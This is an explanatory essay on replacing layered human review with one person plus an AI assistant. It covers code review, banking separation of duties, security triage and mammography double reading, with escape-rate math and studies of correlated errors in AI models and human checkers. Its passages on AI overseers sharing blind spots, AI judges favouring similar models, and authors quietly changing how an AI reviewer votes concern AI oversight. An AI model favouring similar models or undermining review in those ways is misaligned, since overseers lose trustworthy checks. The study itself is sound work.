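# When AI assistants merge several human checks into one

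## Why work is checked more than once, and how an assistant merges the checks

In layered review, work passes two or more separate human checks before it takes effect. Hospitals, banks, security teams and software companies all use it. In all four, an AI assistant can now do part of the checking, or make one person quick enough to do all of it. In merged review, one person with an AI assistant does in a single step what two or more people used to do separately.

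In an ordinary software team, a developer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, a set of proposed edits that must be approved before it is merged into the main version. Usually a colleague reads it first. Atomic Object's *Here’s What I’m Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, a post by a developer at a software consultancy, describes a client team that stopped requiring a colleague's review and let developers merge their own changes once an AI tool had approved them. Some of the team welcomed the speed. Others worried about quality, and about missing requirements now that nobody had to run a colleague's code to see whether it did the right thing. So the team agreed that people would still review anything that touched the data model or the interfaces other programs depend on, that everyone would still be notified of every pull request, and that the team would repair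 its patchy automated tests.

Most of those norms lapsed within a few weeks. In Atomic Object's *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment*, written a couple of months later, the same developer reports that the review tools were good at catching bugs and decent at checking business requirements when the descriptions were good. But a colleague might have suggested a better design or pointed out that someone had already solved the problem, whereas the tool passed working code and the conversation never happened. On a remote team, people also lost track of what the others were doing. The developer has since moved to a smaller team that shares an office, where human review is also optional, and finds this more manageable because people see each other's work anyway. This is one person's impression of two teams, but it suggests that comparing how many bugs the AI and a colleague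 catch is too narrow, because the colleague's review did more than catch bugs.

Much of the pressure to merge checks comes from volume. DX's *What are code reviews even for* reports that over a year at Meta, lines of code per change rose 106% and changes per developer per month rose 51%, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Traditional review by colleagues was also sometimes of little value. In *Party of One for Code Review*, the programmer Beck recalls colleagues rubber-stamping his pull requests, which left him relieved but unsure whether anyone had looked at them.

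### Four kinds of layered review

A four-eyes check is a rule that a second person must examine or approve work before it counts. Requiring two signatures on a cheque is an older, familiar example. Banks now build the rule into their software as "maker–checker", where one employee enters a transaction and another authorises it. Code review by a colleague is also a four-eyes check, and it developed from the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced at IBM in the 1970s. Beck thinks those inspections were too tedious and the casual reviews that succeeded them too shallow.

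Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can both carry it out and approve or conceal it. It comes from accounting, where the employee who receives the cheques should not also reconcile the bank account. Banking rules make it a formal principle. The version on the Reserve Bank of India's website requires banks to segregate duties appropriately and avoid assigning staff conflicting responsibilities. Unlike a four-eyes check, separation of duties protects by dividing powers between people and does not require anyone to re-examine a colleague's work.

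Under tiered escalation, junior staff handle cases first and pass the harder or more serious ones to senior staff. A security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks, often works this way, and probably took the pattern from IT help desks. Senior analysts see only the alerts that junior analysts escalate, so they have no chance to catch the mistake when a junior analyst wrongly closes one.

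Double reading means that two radiologists interpret the same X-ray separately. Lysen (2023), in *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, traces it to tuberculosis screening in the late 1940s. American researchers compared types of X-ray image to learn which was best for finding tuberculosis, and none proved best. But they also compared the judgements of five readers, and found that the readers disagreed with one another in about 30% of cases and with their own earlier readings in about 20%. In 1950 Jacob Yerushalmy, a biostatistician, showed that a second independent reading reduced errors. He also argued that it was worth the money, since a missed case cost far more than a second reading.

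Few clinics took up the idea. Lysen suggests that the prospect of up to twice the workload put many off, and that radiologists were unwilling to share it with cheaper, non-physician readers. Laboratory double reading also fitted real practice badly. British researchers who worked on miners' X-rays noticed that doctors remembered the doubtful films months later, so the same doctor could not give them a fresh second reading. Today, double reading matters most in breast screening. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest double reading over single reading for organised programmes, with consensus or arbitration when the two readers disagree.

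### What a layer supplies

The organisation gets quite different things from the second check in these arrangements, even though they look much the same on a flow chart, with one person's box followed by another's.

| What a layer can supply | How it protects | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| A second chance to spot an error | Another person examines the same evidence and may notice what the first missed | Mammography, code |
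| A split in the power to act | Nobody can complete the act alone, so fraud needs an accomplice | Finance |
| Different skill or information | The case reaches someone who knows more, or knows something else | Security operations, code |
| Time before an action takes effect | Someone can still stop or correct the action while it waits | Finance |
| A second person who answers for the result | Two people have put their names to the work | Finance, code |

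Mammography relies mainly on the second chance to catch an error. The early definition of double reading let the same radiologist do both readings if they were separated in time, which shows that little else mattered. A bank would not accept this for a payment, because a clerk who enters a transfer on Monday and releases it on Tuesday has checked it twice but has had sole control of the money throughout.

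Finance relies on splitting power between people. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a widely used catalogue of security controls. Its text on separation of duties, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, covers the abuse of authorised privileges, not honest mistakes. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* explains that two or more authorised people are much less likely to collude than one person is to misbehave alone. A payment checker who has not found a typing error in years may therefore still be doing the job. NIST's related text on two-person control, in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, advises organisations to consider rotating the duty, since people could defeat the control by colluding.

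In a security operations centre, the senior tier mostly contributes skill. In *The Augmented Analyst*, the security trainer Hubbard lists the steps from raw data to action: staff collect data, detect threats, triage the alerts, investigate the important ones and respond to real threats. A newer analyst may have to find a senior colleague to learn where to start an investigation.

Code review serves several purposes at once. A colleague may catch a bug, may know a part of the system that the author does not, and shares the blame if the change breaks something. Auditors also care that power is split between people. Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* comes from a security company that must satisfy SOC 2, a common audit standard for service companies. The company takes this to mean proving that no single person can push a risky change into live use.

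A second check also adds delay, usually as a side effect. The delay can be useful, because a customer can still call to stop a payment that is waiting for release. In an emergency the same delay does harm, and NIST, in text reproduced by G5 Cybersecurity, tells organisations to weigh that risk before they require two approvals where a response has to be immediate.

### Four ways of merging

One person can cover two tiers. Hubbard saw a demonstration of a tool that proposes questions for an investigator to ask, such as which users logged in to a machine over the past week, or what network connections it made within 15 minutes of an attack tool running on it. With that guidance, a junior analyst can continue without a senior one. Hubbard expects specialist roles to converge, leaving generalists who review and approve the output of several AI agents. The obvious hazard is automation bias, in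 which people follow an automated system's advice, or do nothing because it gave none, instead of looking at the evidence. Missing advice matters just as much here, because an analyst who works through the suggested questions may never think of one the tool left out.

In another arrangement, the AI acts as one of the reviewers. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that an approval from Copilot, the company's AI assistant, can count towards the number a project requires. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Mirage has built a similar system that uses a different model. Its AI can approve low-risk changes, but high-risk ones, such as edits to login code or infrastructure, still need approval from a person other than the author.

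Some companies regard the AI as the better reviewer. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a set of agents that each check a change for one thing, such as safety or whether the code matches its stated purpose. The agents also trace the change's effects through the rest of the program, which people rarely had time to do. Intercom is describing its own system, so its account is a good reason to measure such tools but shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

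Lysen notes that in the 1990s, proponents of computer-aided detection were already offering it as a cheaper alternative to a second radiologist. Official advice on using AI in this role conflicts. AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI* reports that ten Italian scientific societies have issued guidelines under which AI decides which mammograms go to one radiologist and which to two. A shortage of doctors is part of the motive, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*. The European Commission guidelines, as they stood in July 2026, suggest not replacing double reading with a single reader and AI, though the panel rated its certainty in the evidence as very low.

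An organisation can also keep both reviewers but have them read the same AI summary. Every Copilot review now includes a verdict on whether the change is ready to approve, even where that verdict has no formal weight, so every human reviewer who opens the review sees the same opinion. The two checks are still separate on paper, but Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that independence belongs to a pair of checks and cannot be inferred from an organisation chart. Ghanem also argues that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view has already lost some independence. A check is independent in this sense if mistakes in the check before it do not make its own mistakes more likely. If a summary leaves out a problem, both readers may miss it. This is a shared error, meaning one that two checkers tend to miss together.

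Even before AI, two human checkers could make the same errors. They could also fall into social loafing, which means putting in less effort because someone else shares the task. A reviewer who knows that a colleague and a tool will both check the same change has two excuses to check it less carefully.

Finally, the person who directs the AI may also approve its output. A developer asks an agent for a feature, reads the code that comes back and merges it. The same person framed the request and judged the answer, so if they misunderstood what the customer wanted, the mistake is likely to survive both steps. The process can still pass for a four-eyes check, with the machine as author and the human as reviewer. Where a project requires approvals, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that if Copilot requests a person's review of its pull request, that person's approval will not count and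 another reviewer must approve it.

### What speed can and cannot replace

An assistant's speed can make up for some of what the second person supplied. A Copilot review usually takes less than 30 seconds, according to GitHub, so every change can get a second look with almost no delay. An assistant can also supply information. Hubbard points out that no single analyst can remember which systems are critical, which users have elevated access and which services face customers, and that AI can load all of it when ranking alerts. A merged check could plausibly catch errors and supply knowledge as well as the old one or better, most easily where the old one was a rubber stamp, but this has to be measured in each field.

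It does much less to keep power divided. A clerk who can both enter and release payments still controls the money alone, even with a very fast assistant. Giving the AI its own vote restores part of the division, as long as the person under review cannot secretly change how the AI votes. Mirage addresses this problem by classing any edit to its own risk rules as high-risk, so a second human has to approve it.

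Speed also removes the pause before an action takes effect. At Mirage, a person goes back each week over every change the AI approved. This restores the second human check, but only after the code is live. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, which stops or corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which looks across many outputs to prevent the next failure. A weekly review works well for systemic oversight but may come too late to stop a harmful change. The delay matters less when an action is easy to undo, such as a wrong label on a dashboard, than when the problem probably can't wait a week, such as a stolen payment.

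Merging checks also removes the second person who answers for the result. Ghanem accepts that other machines, such as a differently built model or a fixed-rule code analyser, can supply independent judgement for the kinds of fault they cover. But he argues that current governance rules do not let anyone delegate accountability to them. He would also have people keep the authority to decide what the system is supposed to do and the power to halt it. A merged workflow keeps one accountable human, but that person's signature may provide little assurance. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm, and someone who signs alone for more work than they have time to read is close to that position.

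## What a second check adds when errors are shared

A second checker provides a second chance to spot an error, which is the easiest of their contributions to put into numbers. A checker's miss rate is the share of real errors that the checker fails to catch, and the escape rate is the share that pass every check. Suppose one person misses 18% of errors and an equally good colleague then checks the same work. The escape rate will usually be higher than the product of their miss rates, about 3.2%, because the first person has already caught most of the easy errors and those left are harder to spot. Multiplying the miss rates would give the correct escape rate if the errors the first person missed were no harder to spot than the rest.

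### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

Suppose 90% of errors are easy, and each person misses 10% of those. The other 10% are hard, and each person misses 90% of those. These numbers and those in the worked examples below are illustrative.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all errors | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| One person misses | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| Two people both miss | 1% | 81% | 9% |

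Out of 1,000 errors, 900 are easy to catch and 100 are hard. The first person misses 90 easy errors and 90 hard ones, so the share that are hard rises from a tenth to half. The second person catches 81 of the remaining easy errors but only 9 of the hard ones, so 90 errors, or 9%, escape. That is nearly three times the rate predicted by multiplying the two people's miss rates. The second person is as skilled and careful as the first, but misses half of the remaining errors because a larger share of them are hard.

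A third person would help much less. About 74 errors would still escape, 16 fewer than with two people. Multiplying the three miss rates would predict that about 6 errors escape.

To put this generally, let m₁(x) be the chance that the first person misses a particular error x, and m₂(x) the chance that the second person does. If the two do not confer, the chance that both miss that error is m₁(x) × m₂(x). The escape rate is the average of this product over all errors, and the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance:

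escape rate = M₁ × M₂ + Cov(m₁, m₂)

Here M₁ and M₂ are the checkers' overall miss rates, and the covariance measures how far their chances of missing an error rise and fall together from one error to the next. In the example, both checkers miss easy errors 8 percentage points less often than their average of 18%, and hard errors 72 points more often. The covariance is therefore 0.9 × 0.08² + 0.1 × 0.72² = 0.0576, and the escape rate is 3.24% + 5.76% = 9%. Most of the escapes come from the covariance, so an organisation could know both miss rates exactly and still badly misjudge how many errors get through.

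### Some cases are hard for everyone

Engineers worked on this problem in the 1980s for software that had to be extremely reliable, such as flight control. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Supporters assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed how demanding that assumption is in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

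Eckhardt and Lee considered all the programmers who might have done the job, and defined an input's difficulty as the proportion whose programs would fail on it. If two programmers are picked at random from this pool, their programs fail independently only when every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each have a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%, because they share the same condition even though neither affects the other.

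Because both programmers come from the same pool, m₁ and m₂ are the same function, and the covariance becomes the variance of the difficulty. A variance can't be negative, so two checkers from the same pool can at best be independent on average. Eckhardt and Lee also point out that a low failure rate does not imply independence, because even very rare failures can fall on the same few inputs.

The practical effect can be large. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no programmer fails on about 99% of inputs, and at most a tenth of programmers fail on any other input. A majority vote among five versions cuts the chance of failure by a factor of about 100, whereas the independence assumption predicts a factor of more than 100,000. Getting the chance of failure below one in a billion would take seventeen versions, rather than the five predicted under independence. Eckhardt and Lee chose these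 figures because they had no data on real difficulty, but the example does not depend on any input that defeats most programmers.

When more than half the pool would fail on an input, adding more versions to a majority vote makes a wrong majority more likely. Most second checks avoid this because either person can object. In the easy-and-hard example, a panel of three that decided by majority would let about 12% of errors through, more than would get past two people who can each stop the work alone. Letting anyone object also causes more false alarms.

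In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported a direct test on human programmers in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities separately write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor as part of a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment, and was then tested on a million more.

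Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults affected more than one program, and the shared ones tended to be more obscure. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others.

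Knight and Leveson offer several possible explanations, including that some parts of a problem are simply harder, and that compilers and tests tend to catch individual slips but miss the misconceptions people share. The second seems especially relevant to review, because a colleague who looks at code after it has passed the automated tests probably faces the same kind of remaining errors. Still, the experiment used one small problem, the programmers were mostly students with little professional experience, and writing a program is a different task from checking one. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may work less well than the independence assumption predicts.

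Two checkers can also miss fewer errors together than independence would predict. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Cases that are hard under one method may be easy under the other, so m₁ and m₂ can differ and the covariance can be negative. For example, if two kinds of error are equally common, one person might miss 10% of the first kind and 50% of the second, while a colleague does the reverse. Each misses 30% overall, so independence would predict that 9% of errors get past both, but the true figure is 5%. Together they let through fewer errors than the pair who each missed 18%, even though each of them misses far more alone.

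That makes a case for choosing a second checker who is different, even if that checker is somewhat less accurate individually. Littlewood and Miller showed only that this is possible in theory, and that different methods make different failures likely. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Training two reviewers on the same past mistakes could plausibly have the same effect. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the field in *Modelling software design diversity* and found clear evidence that using diverse versions improves reliability, but no agreement about how much. They considered the independence assumption untenable, which left engineers with the hard job of measuring how dependent the failures were.

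### One reviewer with an assistant

The fair comparison for merged review is therefore with two people whose errors overlap. In the example, their escape rate is 9%, not 3.2%.

With one assisted reviewer, an error can escape in two ways. The AI may miss it, and the person then fails to find it too. Or the AI may flag it correctly, and the person dismisses the flag. Let a be the AI's miss rate, h the person's miss rate on the errors the AI missed, and d the share of correct AI flags that the person dismisses. Then:

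escape rate = a·h + (1 − a)·d

Suppose the person misses 80% of the errors the AI misses (h = 0.8), since people may search less carefully after a machine has looked, and 2% of the errors the AI catches still escape (d = 0.02). If the AI misses 8% of errors, the escape rate is 6.4% + 1.8% = 8.2%, which is lower than with the two-person check that merging replaces. If the AI misses 15%, the escape rate is 12% + 1.7% = 13.7%, which is higher. The two arrangements are equal when the AI misses just under 9%. Even at 13.7%, merging lets fewer errors through than one person working alone, who misses 18%. A trial that compares assisted with unassisted individuals could therefore make merging look good when it is worse than the two-person check.

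The AI's accuracy is only part of the calculation, as these variations show.

| AI misses (a) | Person misses what the AI missed (h) | Person dismisses correct flags (d) | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80% | 2% | 8.2% |
| 15% | 80% | 2% | 13.7% |
| 15% | 18% | 2% | 4.4% |
| 8% | 80% | 10% | 15.6% |

In the third row, the person finds the errors that the AI missed as easily as any others, and the escape rate with the less accurate AI is now about half the rate with two people. The same tool can therefore make a review process much better or much worse, depending on h, which a vendor's accuracy figures usually don't measure. The last row uses the more accurate AI, but the person dismisses one in ten of its correct flags. That could easily happen if the tool raised so many false alarms that people stopped taking its flags seriously.

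Shared difficulty raises h even if the person works as hard as ever. If the AI finds the same errors easy and hard as people do, h is 0.5, as it was for the second person in the original example, and any loss of attention raises it further. An AI with exactly the same strengths and weaknesses as a human colleague, paired with a fully attentive reviewer, would give an escape rate of about 10.6%. This is 1.6 points higher than the 9% for two people, and the difference comes entirely from dismissed flags. The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI, because the 9% figure assumes that people never dismiss a human colleague's objections.

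Keeping both people but giving them the same assistant does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose both use the AI that misses 15% of errors, with h at 0.8 and d at 0.02, and their misses are otherwise unrelated. Each assisted person lets through 13.7% of errors. If their misses were fully independent, 1.9% of errors would get past both. Instead, 9.6% do, because both people are likely to miss the errors that the AI misses. That is slightly worse than the same two people did without AI.

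The escape rate is also a share of errors, so the number that escape can rise even when the rate falls. If merged review lets a team approve twice as much work, with errors just as common in it, an escape rate of 8.2% lets through about 1.8 times as many errors as the old 9% did. Whether that is acceptable depends on the value of the extra work and the harm each error does.

### Measuring how far two checks overlap

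Ghanem defines a coincident-failure ratio to measure the overlap between the errors of a builder, who may introduce a flaw, and a verifier, who may miss it. The ratio is the observed rate at which flaws escape divided by the rate expected if the two failed independently, which is the builder's flaw rate times the verifier's miss rate on flaws that someone else planted. Equivalently, it is the verifier's miss rate on the builder's flaws divided by the miss rate on other people's.

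The idea adapts easily to two reviewers:

coincident-failure ratio = share of errors both miss ÷ (M₁ × M₂)

A ratio of 1 means the reviewers fail independently. Above 1, they tend to miss the same errors, and below 1, each tends to catch what the other misses. In the easy-and-hard example, the ratio is 9 ÷ 3.24, or about 2.8. It is about 0.6 for the pair with opposite weaknesses and about 5.1 for the two people sharing an assistant. The ratio also equals the second reviewer's miss rate on errors the first missed, divided by the second reviewer's overall miss rate. In the easy-and-hard example, that is 50% ÷ 18%, again about 2.8.

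The ratio is easy to misread without the miss rates. If two people each miss 18% of errors, their ratio can't exceed about 5.6, which they would reach if they missed exactly the same ones. Two programs that each fail once in a thousand runs could have a ratio of 1,000 and still rarely fail. Estimating the ratio also requires a set of known errors, since nobody can directly count the errors that every check missed.

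### How often AI models make the same mistakes

These overlaps matter when one AI model reviews another's work, or when an organisation adds a second AI reviewer in the hope of a second opinion. Some of the best evidence comes from a repeat of the 1986 experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original anti-missile specification to AI coding agents instead of students, trying 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed the acceptance test then ran on a million further cases.

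Of these 48 programs, 27 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs written in different languages and by agents from different companies.

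Voting still helped, because it is good at removing mistakes that only one program makes, but it does little about a mistake that two members of a team share. Ron and colleagues tested every possible team of three programs. The average number of failures fell from about 387 for a single program to about 131 for a team, and the share with no failures rose from 56% to 68%. Much of the fall in the average came from one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures and could usually be outvoted by the other two members of its team. At the 95th percentile, the number of failures barely fell, from 429 to 419.

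Coincident failures were 3.7 times the expected number here and about ten times in 1986. This difference doesn't show that AI agents are more independent than students, because the ratio depends heavily on which programs are in the pool. When Ron and colleagues looked at each programming language separately, it ranged from about 17 to 155.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered many more tasks. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt, and excluded programs that failed a few basic tests. About 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, rising to 72% on edge cases such as the largest allowed input. Letting five programs vote raised the share of problems solved perfectly from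 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

Using different models helped most, while changing the prompt or the programming language made much less difference. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Asking the same model to review again with a different prompt is probably a poor substitute for using a different model, although this experiment tested writing programs, not reviewing them. But the strongest pair of models solved slightly fewer problems than the better of the two did alone. Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and found that failures that looked different in the tests often had the same underlying cause.

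Evidence on whether this overlap grows as models improve is mixed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Simply counting how often models agree would be misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must often agree just by both being right. So they adjusted for this:

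similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. A score of zero therefore means that two models agree no more than chance would predict. Two models that give different wrong answers count as disagreeing. By this measure, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

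Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code. Stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones, although repeated attempts by the same model still failed in similar ways. Both findings could be right, because the studies used different tasks and measures, and the code study excluded problems that were too easy or too hard for most models. Neither study included the strongest models now in use. An organisation can't safely assume that upgrading its AI reviewer will make shared errors more or less common.

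When Goel and colleagues had nine AI models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key, the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after an adjustment for accuracy. One Qwen model, for instance, judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a more accurate Llama model to be right 67% of the time. This correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the favouritism, but it is a reason to avoid choosing an AI reviewer that closely resembles the AI author.

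Only one of these experiments, a very small one, tested AI models as code reviewers. Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of five short functions, each breaking a specialist rule that the code did not state, and had four AI tools review each function five times. In every run, all four missed the bug that broke a medical-coding rule under which certain codes for external causes of injury can't be the main diagnosis. Another bug swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Only Gemini caught it, and it did so in every run. Claude's reviews asserted that the swapped values were correct.

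A different model can therefore catch one error but miss another that requires knowledge none of the models has. Zietsman chose these bugs to be obscure, and two of the four tools used models from the same company, so the detection rates are weak evidence about ordinary code. In an earlier round, Claude caught every textbook bug in every run. Automated tests based on the specialist rules caught all the planted bugs, although Zietsman wrote the tests knowing where the bugs were.

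### People share blind spots too

One could object that people share errors too, because they read the same textbooks, learn the same habits and find the same things difficult. Knight and Leveson found shared errors among human programmers. If shared errors disqualify an AI reviewer, they should also disqualify a colleague with the same training.

Ghanem accepts much of this, and he doesn't claim that people are independent of one another. He argues that a person and an AI learn in different ways from different material, so they should share fewer errors than two AI models do. His evidence is indirect. Tiny alterations to an image that reliably fool image-recognition systems affect people only when they have very little time to look, and even then the effect is much weaker. This suggests that people and machines can fail differently, but the alterations are deliberate attacks, and we may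 learn little from them about the ordinary mistakes that people and AI models miss in a payment or a code change.

The reply is right about the standard that merged review has to meet. Two people with the same training may already let through several times more errors than they would if their mistakes were independent, and an AI that misses different errors could be a better partner than a second person. But the reply does not show that any particular AI is a better partner. None of the AI experiments above measured how often a person misses the errors that the AI has missed, which is the most important quantity here.

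Shared errors can also spread more widely when the checker is a model. Two radiologists at one hospital may share a blind spot that radiologists elsewhere do not have. If thousands of organisations use the same model, they can all acquire the same blind spot at once, and an attacker who finds it can use it against all of them. Traditional ways of securing independence do not address this. Ghanem points to IEEE 1012, an engineering standard under which the people who verify a system should be technically, managerially and financially independent of those who build it. Two companies could meet all three conditions and still license the same model.

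## How people check when a colleague or a machine also checks

The number of errors a second check catches depends partly on how carefully the second person looks, and people often look less carefully when they know a colleague or a machine is also checking. Psychologists have mostly studied these two cases separately, calling the first social loafing and the second automation bias. Merged review removes a colleague and adds a machine, so its effect on how carefully people check depends on which of the two they rely on more.

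### When a colleague is also checking

In *Monitoring and cross-checking automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people work in a simulated chemical plant control room. They did three tasks at once, including checking an automatic process that rarely went wrong. Some worked alone, while others believed a crewmate was checking the same process in parallel and shared responsibility for it. Those with a crewmate checked significantly less often. Even with both crewmates' checks added together, a pair did not check significantly more often than one person alone.

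In later experiments, fewer checks meant more missed failures, though that doesn't always follow. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, compared people working alone with people who had a partner. When partners expected the researchers to judge only the team's results, each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two together did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, each found about as many failures as people working alone, and the two together did better than one person.

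A 25% drop does not fully explain why the first group of pairs gained nothing. Suppose someone working alone finds 60% of failures and each partner in a pair finds 45%. Together, the partners would still find about 70% if their misses were independent. The pairs would gain nothing only if people working alone already found nearly 90%, or if partners tended to miss the same failures. The experiments may also have been too small to detect a modest gain. Still, the feedback result suggests the partners were able to check properly but had less reason to.

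Those partners worked side by side, but in most offices the second checker works after the first and can see the first verdict. Cymek and Manzey tested that arrangement in 2022. The second checkers loafed only when they could see the first verdict. Even then, the pairs did better than one checker, so a half-hearted second check can still help.

### What double checks achieve in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before one of them gives it, especially if the drug is dangerous or the patient is a child. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

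The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. Almost all the rest were primed, meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by asking a colleague to confirm that a syringe held 5 mg of morphine. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check than without, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error was wide, from 35% lower to 21% higher, partly because nurses skipped or cut short the check on only 231 doses, leaving few for comparison. The study therefore found no benefit from primed checks but can't rule out a useful one.

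For the other 1,577 doses the double check was optional, and nurses chose to do one about a quarter of the time. The odds of an error were 29% lower with a double check, a significant difference. A nurse who asks for a second opinion may have a particular doubt, which gives the colleague something definite to look for. The nurses who ask may also be more careful, and the study can't separate these explanations.

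A record that two people checked shows very little about what the second person did. In Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, a consultant who used to observe hospital wards recalls that some nurses talked about a "goldfish check", in which a colleague glanced from a distance at a clear bag of saline and could confirm only that it had no goldfish in it. The consultant also saw very thorough checks, particularly when a nurse was new or a drug was potent.

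Other hospital research is limited, and its results are mixed. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and rated only three as good. One of the three found significantly fewer errors with double checking, one found no association, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. No study examined whether double checking reduced harm to patients. An older study, which *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes as a classic, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checking and 2.98 with single checking. That is 29% fewer, but the researchers doubted that such a small absolute difference mattered clinically.

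Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence that double checking beats single checking. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, objected in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies were lacking, but defended independent double checks if hospitals use them judiciously. Both positions are reasonable, because only three of the 13 studies reviewed reported whether the checks were independent or primed, and the other ten can't be used to assess independent checks.

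Outside healthcare, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, found only nine studies, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, and proofreading and visual search in psychology laboratories. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. The review may not be independent support for the control-room experiments, because it probably includes some of them. A summary by Human Reliability describes the review's chemical studies as finding that pairs cross-checked automated systems less. According to the same summary, most of the nine studies used small numbers of university students and none published a calculation of how many participants it needed, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

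This research supports much of the case for dropping a layer of checking. An organisation shouldn't assume that a second check catches errors just because it has always required one. If the first person announces the answer, both share the responsibility and nobody finds out how well either of them did, the second check may catch very little, and merging the two might lose almost no error detection. Second checks can also take a lot of time. Those that Westbrook and colleagues timed took 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours for every thousand doses, which nurses could spend on something more useful.

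Dropping a second check is harder to justify when the check is independent or the checker gets individual feedback. The hospital studies barely tested independent checks, and Cymek found a benefit when checkers got individual feedback. None of this research measured fraud, so it doesn't justify letting one person at a bank control a payment.

### When a machine is also checking

In the late 1990s the psychologist Skitka tested how people monitor a system when a machine is monitoring it too, and described the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced when they needed to respond and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

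The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid recommended the wrong action, and students followed the bad advice 3.92 times on average, even though the instruments in front of them contradicted it. Yet students with the aid did better overall, as these average scores show. The middle row is the last row minus the first.

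| Correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events the aid got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid raised the success rate by about 13 percentage points on events it handled correctly and lowered it by about 52 points on those it got wrong. Students did better overall with the aid because it was wrong only 12% of the time. If these effects stayed the same, it would stop helping once it was wrong about 20% of the time. This estimate is rough because people might rely less on a worse aid. The overall score also counts every event equally, but in real work the few problems a machine misses could be the most serious.

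On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%, so they did not simply trust it too much. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This resembles social loafing with a machine in place of the colleague, but a correlation among about 40 students is weak evidence that the feeling caused the errors.

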